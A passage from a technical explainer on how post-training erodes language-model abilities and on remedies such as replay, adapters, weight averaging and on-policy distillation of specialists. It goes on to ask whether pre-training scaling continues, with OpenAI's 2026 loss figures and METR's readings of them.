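Reinforcement learning can also erode abilities when a developer runs several stages in a row. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes losses that accumulated as training moved from one objective to the next. In an experiment described in the company's earlier report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), SFT had taught a small model to write responses of up to 64,000 tokens. When reinforcement learning began with a shorter limit, the model lost some of its ability to reason at length, and raising the limit later did not fully restore it. Running reinforcement learning at the full length from the start worked better.

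### Does longer pre-training make a model more fragile?

The amount of pre-training may also affect how much a base model forgets when it is fine-tuned. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints saved at different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction training, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token version did no better than one trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

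The team calls this catastrophic overtraining and attributes it to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. They pre-trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Early in pre-training, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but eventually the added sensitivity outweighs the improvement. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reduces the damage, but also limits what the model learns.

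Evidence from larger models does not yet confirm this. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in the smaller model began at roughly 2,500. If the threshold grows in proportion to size, which nobody has established, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. Qwen 3 32B was trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter and still became a strong reasoning model, though it might have been better with less pre-training. Springer and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in their experiments and left reinforcement learning for later work. Researchers are still studying the effect, for example in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026).

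### Less varied and less calibrated output

A model can also lose variety. Yue and colleagues, for example, found that RLVR reduces the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. *GLM-4.5* describes a partial remedy. As reinforcement learning concentrates the model's probability on fewer responses, Z.ai raises the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. It chooses the highest temperature that lowers performance on a validation set by no more than 1%.

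Writing style narrows too. According to *GLM-5*, training only on model-generated responses tends to produce wordy, formulaic text, so Z.ai added responses by expert human writers as examples of style. The paper presents this as an observation and does not isolate the effect of the human examples.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it considerably worse. That result predates current reasoning models, but there is reason to expect a similar effect when training rewards only correct answers. Suppose a model cannot tell many questions apart, and its most probable answer to them is right 70% of the time. It gets the most reward by always giving that answer, so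 training pushes the answer's probability towards 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%.

### Replay, adapters, penalties and averaging

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an American AI company, measured several remedies in one experiment. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. It started from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and continued training on the documents. Half-way remedies produced half-way results, as these percentage scores show:

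| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

The third row uses replay, which means mixing in data similar to that used to train the old ability. Replay prevented most of the loss in instruction following, but the model learned less about the documents. No mixture fully preserved the original IFEval score.

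Replayed responses that Qwen3-8B had written itself protected its chat ability better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B, as expected from the link between forgetting and distance. But SFT on a model's own responses can still make it worse at following instructions. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own samples, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The likely reason is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, so the first update changes the model, and the fixed samples no longer match its new distribution.

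Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, limit which changes training can make. The developer freezes each large weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds to it:

W′ = W + B × A

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has 2 × 4,096 × 32, or about 262,000, adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the document experiment, the adapter learned less than full training and still lost some instruction following. The digit experiment suggests why, since the size of a change in the weights predicted forgetting poorly. However, the developer can remove an adapter to restore the original model for requests that don't need the new material.

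A KL penalty directly limits how much the model's behaviour changes, but this includes changes the developer wants. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. *GLM-4.5* omits the penalty from reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *RL's Razor*, on-policy training caused little forgetting without a penalty, so omitting it may do less harm than expected.

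Weight averaging combines models after training. If several models θ₁ to θ_K started from the same checkpoint θ₀, the developer can add together their changes:

θ = θ₀ + Σ αᵢ × (θᵢ − θ₀)

where αᵢ sets how much of each model's change to include. This needs no further training, but results vary. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a see-saw effect, in which improving one domain makes another worse. By contrast, *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which averaging recovered most of the gains of the more elaborate methods. Averaging may work best when the models have not moved far apart. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), which combines models that have diverged a long way, uses it only to give distillation a better starting point. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) also starts from an average, which saves the developer from designing another SFT stage that balances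 every domain.

### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates text that a teacher model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence at every position:

KL(student‖teacher) = average of [log π_student(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log π_teacher(xₜ | earlier tokens)]

with the average taken over tokens xₜ that the student samples. In practice, developers can reuse software for reinforcement learning and give each token the advantage

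Aₜ = log π_teacher(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log π_student(xₜ | earlier tokens)

If the student gives a token it wrote a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write that token. If the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write it. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage.

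Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the difference with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong, because the ice would have melted. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that led the student towards arithmetic, but hardly penalised the wrong answer, which followed predictably from the earlier mistake.

To repair its document assistant, the company used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. This raised the IFEval score from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%. The score on document questions also rose, from 36% to 41%, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better can better use what it knows. The method keeps comparing the student's latest output with a fixed teacher, so small errors do not accumulate as they do in SFT on saved responses.

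On-policy distillation also takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 55.0% to 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or to 74.4% after about 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the starting model. Distillation needed 50 to 100 times less compute because it only had to copy a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found.

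A student can learn this way only if it sometimes writes tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. The company's model could not have learned the contents of the documents from scratch this way, because it would almost never have written the right names and facts. So the company trained it on the documents first, then used distillation to repair the damage from that training. When no suitable teacher exists, a model may be able to serve as its own. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert's demonstration in the prompt of one copy of the model and use that copy to teach another whose prompt lacks the demonstration.

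### Training specialists and combining them

Many laboratories now avoid training one model on everything in sequence. They make several copies of a model, train each for a different domain, and then teach a single student what the specialists have learned. Separate teams can tune each specialist without disturbing the others. The difficult step is combining them, and the main recipes do it in different ways:

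| Model | Teachers | How the developer combines them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Three experts: reasoning, agents and general chat | SFT on their filtered responses |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Specialists in six domains, plus writing and general questions | Training on their responses, then reinforcement learning on all domains together |
| GLM-5 | Checkpoints from its own earlier stages | On-policy distillation |
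| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in domains such as search, coding, mathematics and safety | On-policy distillation, by default with task rewards as well |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | On-policy distillation over the whole vocabulary |

Z.ai trained each GLM-4.5 expert with a small amount of SFT, to give it basic skills, and then with reinforcement learning. It collected millions of responses from the experts and removed repetitive, truncated and incorrect ones. For tasks with tools, it also checked that the expert had reached the right final state. It then trained the base model on the remaining responses, including some without visible reasoning so that the model could also answer quickly. Removing the 50% of prompts with the shortest responses improved performance in mathematics and science by 2–4%, and using four responses for each hard prompt added another 1–2%.

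*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a similar method, training every specialist with large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that a model trained on the specialists' responses performed only slightly below them, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap. The company trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage because training on them one after another had caused forgetting.

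A student model that learns from saved responses is trained only on situations that its teachers reached. Once it makes a mistake that they would not have made, it has no example of how to continue, and one error can lead to another. This matters most in long tasks. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* gives this known weakness as its reason for using on-policy distillation.

Z.ai changed its method for GLM-5, running reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use. It finished with on-policy distillation, using checkpoints from the end of earlier stages as teachers. Each teacher scored the student on prompts from that teacher's own training. *GLM-5* reports that the distillation quickly recovered skills lost during the earlier stages. It also needed only one attempt per prompt, because it used the teacher's probabilities instead of comparing each attempt's reward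 with a group average.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active. After general SFT, Xiaomi trained the specialists separately, mostly with reinforcement learning. The student then attempted prompts from every domain, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scored its tokens. The advantage of a token was

Aₜ = log(π_teacher(xₜ) / π_student(xₜ)) + α × A_reward

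where A_reward depends on whether the whole attempt succeeded and α sets how much that counts. With the first term alone, the student aims only to match its teacher. The second lets it go further when it finds something that works better.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the joint stage of reinforcement learning with distillation. The student minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from the specialists:

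loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(π_student‖πᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight given to specialist i. Most earlier systems estimated each divergence from the single token that the student happened to write. DeepSeek found such estimates noisy and sometimes unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries. Storing all those probabilities for over ten large teachers would take too much memory. DeepSeek instead saves each teacher's last internal vector and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed.

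*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialists using only the probability of each sampled token instead of the full comparison, with no task rewards. Not every laboratory uses on-policy distillation. In course material for the RLHF Book, Lambert and Timbers describe Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which combines three specialists through SFT on their responses and then continues with reinforcement learning.

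Adding specialists doesn't have to add much compute. For Solar Open 2, only one teacher scores each attempt, so scoring takes the same compute with twelve teachers as with one. The teachers' weights are kept in ordinary memory and loaded onto the GPUs in turn.

Distillation can itself make the student model forget skills in areas that no specialist covers. NVIDIA therefore included an earlier checkpoint of the student among the teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Branch and Consolidate*. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same safeguard in Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5.

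### What the combined model loses

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares the student with the best teacher on each benchmark. The results below are for benchmarks where that teacher was a separate model:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
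| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| τ²-bench, telecommunications only | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains is nearly true for mathematics, programming and customer service, where the differences are too small to mean much. It is not true for web search, where the student closed only 2.9 points of the 9.2-point gap with its teacher. The search teacher was also the only one in the table trained with SFT instead of reinforcement learning, so it may have moved further from the student and become harder to copy on-policy, though a single case cannot establish that.

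Creative writing also got worse. Before distillation, the student had been the best model on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a judge compares responses. Its score there then fell from 90.1 to 86.2, while its score on the hard general prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1. The effect of combining specialists was therefore small on average but uneven, and a user who cared mainly about search or fiction would have noticed a loss.

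DeepSeek provides a different comparison. Along with the general V3.2, it made V3.2-Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning. The table gives percentage scores, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5 (19,000) | 99.2 (27,000) |
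| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 (16,000) | 88.7 (27,000) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 82.4 (7,000) | 85.7 (16,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.1 (21,000) | 30.6 (35,000) |

Speciale leads by 3 to 7 points, but this overstates how much performance is lost by training a general model. For Speciale, DeepSeek also relaxed the penalty on long responses and added training on mathematical proofs. Speciale wrote 40–130% more tokens, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that loosening the length limit improves performance. Some of the gap therefore comes from the general model's shorter answers.

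### When to keep a narrow model

A separate narrow model makes most sense when its users need one kind of work in large quantities and can check the results. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a well-trained small model can outperform a larger general one in its own domain, and that a company can run it on its own computers to protect private data. A small model is also much cheaper to run, since one with 8 billion parameters needs about a thirteenth of the compute per token of Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters. Losing other abilities, such as translating French, doesn't matter if the model is only used to sort insurance claims.

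Specialists are also worth keeping where combining them works badly, as with Xiaomi's search teacher, or where two uses need conflicting behaviour. Speciale, for example, suits someone who wants the best solution to a hard problem and will accept long reasoning, while most users would prefer a shorter answer. If the same users switch between these needs, a removable adapter, or software that sends each request to the right model, may be better than another round of training.

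A combined model is usually better for open-ended work, because one task can require several specialities. An agent fixing a software problem may have to search the web, follow a company's rules and explain its changes to a customer. A narrow model's lead can also be short-lived, as when OpenAI's general o3 overtook the specially trained o1-ioi. The developer therefore has to weigh the benefit of specialising against the cost of retraining the specialist each time a better general model appears.

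## Does more pre-training still make models better?

A larger base model is one likely reason why Kimi K3, before any extra coding training, beat Cognition's earlier coding specialist. Whether developers can keep making such gains depends on whether (1) a base model's loss keeps falling as they add compute and improve their methods, (2) lower loss still leads to better performance on tasks, and (3) the improvement is worth the cost. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, did well on the first two and badly on the third. People who spoke of a "wall" in pre-training often treated all three as one question.

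### What ten times the compute buys

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. The curve keeps falling toward zero, which can't be right for real text, because nobody could predict every next word with certainty.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula that does have a limit:

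L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added because the network is finite, and the third is the loss added because the training text is finite. People usually call this the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test it.

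Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Ten times the compute therefore means about 3.2 times as many of each. Starting from Chinchilla itself, the formula gives:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | – |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
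| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor, so the gains shrink but never reach zero. The first increase raises the probability of the typical correct token by about 7%. The third raises it by less than 4% and takes a hundred times as much compute as the first. The formula predicted diminishing returns from the start, so a smaller gain from a larger model does not show that it has failed.

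The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data in 2024 and obtained a higher floor, 1.82, and a steeper benefit from extra text. With their constants, the first fall is 0.053 instead of 0.072. Both versions assume that fresh text of the same quality is always available, but a developer may have trouble finding 44 trillion good tokens.

Chinchilla also gave early evidence for the second claim. It took about as much compute to train as Gopher, an older DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla's loss is 0.057 lower according to the formula. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%. So a seemingly trivial difference in loss can come with a clear difference in test scores, at least between models trained in the same way.

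### The "wall" reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was not reliably better at programming. Bloomberg then reported similarly disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

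None of these reports included a loss figure. They described how useful the models seemed, sometimes compared with what people inside the companies had hoped for, so they were relevant mainly to the second and third claims.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, Orion's developers judged it during training by its loss on internal code held out of the training data, because they had come to distrust public benchmarks, whose questions often appear in large training corpora.

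OpenAI's launch figures compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

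GPT-4.5 disappointed many people because o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model, beat it in mathematics and programming. But o3-mini had gone through extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning and GPT-4.5 had not, so we can learn little about pre-training from comparing them. GPT-4.5 did better on every test than GPT-4o, which also answered without long reasoning. It also beat o3-mini by a wide margin in factual recall, which fits the view that knowledge comes mostly from pre-training.

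This is the basis of the argument that GPT-4.5 was on trend: that it improved on its predecessors by about as much as the extra pre-training should have produced, and looked weak only because reasoning models had arrived in the meantime. OpenAI's loss figures, published 21 months later, support part of this argument. Loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.037 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The second fall is smaller, as the Chinchilla formula would predict, but OpenAI has not said how much compute either step took, so outsiders cannot check whether 0.037 matches the formula.

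GPT-4.5's main problem was its price. OpenAI charged $75 for a million input tokens and $150 for a million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service, saying that GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks for far less money. OpenAI kept the cheaper model even though GPT-4.5's base model was better at prediction, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902 for GPT-4.1.

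### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published the figures on 22 November 2026 because he wants laboratories to use loss as a shared measure of progress, and eventually as a basis for limits on it. Publishing them also gave competitors what he calls "a clearer picture of where we stand". The values in the table come from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report on his chart. OpenAI measured them on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The last column converts each value into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

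| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 40% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 41% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 41% |
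| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 42% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 44% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 46% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

The typical probability of 47% is a geometric mean, not the share of tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses correctly. Many tokens in code, such as closing brackets, are nearly certain, while a few are very hard to guess.

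The rise from 40% to 47% compounds over successive tokens. For a 20-token line of code, a fall in loss of 0.152 per token makes the exact line e^(20 × 0.152), or about 21, times more probable. The hard tokens are likely to be the ones where the programmer had to make a decision, so a model may have to understand more of the program to predict them better.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, 33 months later, the loss fell by only 0.025. In that time OpenAI's products went from a chatbot that often failed at competition mathematics to agents that could work on software for hours. Mowshowitz therefore credits post-training and reasoning for nearly all of the company's progress in those years. The measured loss supports this inference, but loss on general code may barely reflect the effect of the reasoning traces that developers now include in mid-training.

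The stretch also isn't evidence that OpenAI could no longer lower its models' loss. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, and no later release matched it for a year. The company chose to sell models that were worse at prediction and cheaper to run.

### How sharp was the acceleration in 2026?

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models, leaving out the internal one. The first falls by 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

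The ratio is sensitive to the starting point because the earlier decline was uneven. Three-quarters of the fall before 2026 came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss fell by 0.009 a year, which would make the speed-up about seventeenfold. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year, which makes the change of pace look much smaller. The decline is faster in 2026 under all these choices, but the estimate of how much faster is not very reliable.

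One of several objections to the data concerns the tokenizer. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.913 / 0.95, or 0.961, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a substantial improvement. This could explain some of the flat stretch between 2023 and 2025, which would weaken the claim that pre-training barely improved. It cannot explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

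The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Every model predicts the same text, so a difficult passage raises all their losses together, which makes random error less of a problem. Systematic error is a bigger concern. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. He points out that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than on everything else.

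Ivanov tested this on open-weight models. He measured each model's loss on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one kind of text well also predicted the others well, and his conclusions hardly changed with which kind he used. This supports Mowshowitz, who doubts that the curve is an artefact. But it doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's models may have shifted towards code more than the open ones did.

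### A backlog of delayed work

Another objection accepts the figures but disputes what they mean. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, its models benefited all at once from two years of research and the larger computers it had bought in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. Outsiders think very large training runs take three to four months each, so the five or six months from Spud to GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for one or two.

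The figures fit this account quite well. Loss fell by 0.073 in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by an average of 0.041 a year over the 44 months from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, including the steep part. OpenAI's pre-training gains slowed and then partly recovered.

The two readings imply very different rates of future progress. If OpenAI can sustain a fall of 0.156 a year, the loss of its released models will fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, that would take almost three years. If gw is right about the backlog, the curve will flatten once OpenAI has used up the delayed work. The lower loss of the internal model suggests that this had not happened by November 2026.

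Anthropic's data gives some further support to the backlog account. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki with his own company's loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own text, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, and only loosely. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce roughly this pattern, with a sharp change at OpenAI and a mild one at Anthropic, though the change at Anthropic still needs its own explanation.

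### Why capability indices show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden fall in loss should produce a sudden rise in capability. METR looked for such a rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the METR Capability Index (MCI), each of which combines results from many tests into a single score. Neither index shows one in early 2026.

The ECI did accelerate, but OpenAI's loss was hardly changing at the time. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that the length of task models can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40% faster that October. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers did more reinforcement learning and spent more compute on each answer. It found no acceleration in a fourth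 measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

The timing also differs between companies. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates ECI scores by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. He suspects that each acceleration began when the company scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the largest changes in the rate of capability growth have so far followed post-training, regardless of how the loss was changing.

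Techkoll summarises an explanation for the missing break in 2026 that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on 5 December. They suggest that capability depends on how well the base model predicts and how well the finished model uses additional output tokens. A model that checks its work and recovers from dead ends gains a lot from writing more. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so improving this skill raises a model's score even if the base model stays the same.

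An invented example shows how two uneven trends can add up to a smooth one:

| Period | Gain from better prediction | Gain from better use of tokens | Total gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

METR describes this as a hypothesis, and it published the note with less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, the 2026 break should appear in tests that stop models from reasoning at length. One finding fits this prediction. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that as perplexity falls, its models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. But the hypothesis also requires progress in the use of tokens to have slowed at about the same time as pre-training sped up. That would be something of a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and compute from token use to pre-training.

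A simpler possibility is that the indices are too noisy, or too close to the top of their range, to show a break within nine months. Progress on long projects might also take longer to appear in the indices than progress on short tests.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. His objection is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his examples, which combine loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index:

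| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The first four rows allow a rough comparison of the two ways to improve GPT-4o. Better pre-training lowered the loss by 0.028 and added 10 points (GPT-4.5). Reasoning training did not change the loss but added 15.5 points (o1), and more of it added another 6.5 (o3). The table supports Kaplan's point, but it also supports the claim he is qualifying, because GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models and was clearly more capable than GPT-4o, the other model without reasoning training.

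Loss would not reflect these gains even if OpenAI measured it differently. The overfeed.news article *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) quotes the company as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Reasoning helps a model find answers that can be worked out, but it helps much less in predicting which of several reasonable variable names a programmer picked.

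To estimate the split for open-weight models, Ivanov fitted the ECI as a linear function of base-model loss and release date. His sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the ECI. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year.

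About half of the progress at the open-weight frontier was therefore associated with lower loss, but the evidence doesn't show that lower loss caused it. Release date is a proxy for everything else that improved over those 18 months, and laboratories with better base models probably also do better post-training, which could make loss look more important than it is. Ivanov doesn't know whether the split holds for closed models.

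Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change a model's loss without changing its ability, by altering how it arranges training or formats the test. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test, and the logarithm of zero would make its loss infinite. Yet it could be as capable as any other model. This matters mainly if companies agree to limits based on loss, since they would then have a reason to make their loss look worse. Pachocki had no such reason when he published his figures. Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous route.

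### More compute or better methods?

A lower loss can come from a larger training run or from a better one. Improved architectures, cleaner data and better training algorithms all reduce the compute needed for a given loss. Researchers combine the two in a single quantity:

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency relative to an older method

If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss, a run that uses it with ten times the compute has thirty times the effective compute. Pachocki's chart shows release dates, not compute, so it cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Raschka reads the chart as proof that pre-training is not plateauing, but asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

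The Chinchilla formula can at least suggest how much effective compute the changes represent. Suppose that each tenfold increase removes 29% of the loss above the floor, as in the earlier calculation. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table tries three values:

| Assumed floor | GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (33 months) | GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra (11 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 5 times |
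| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 14 times |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 48 times |

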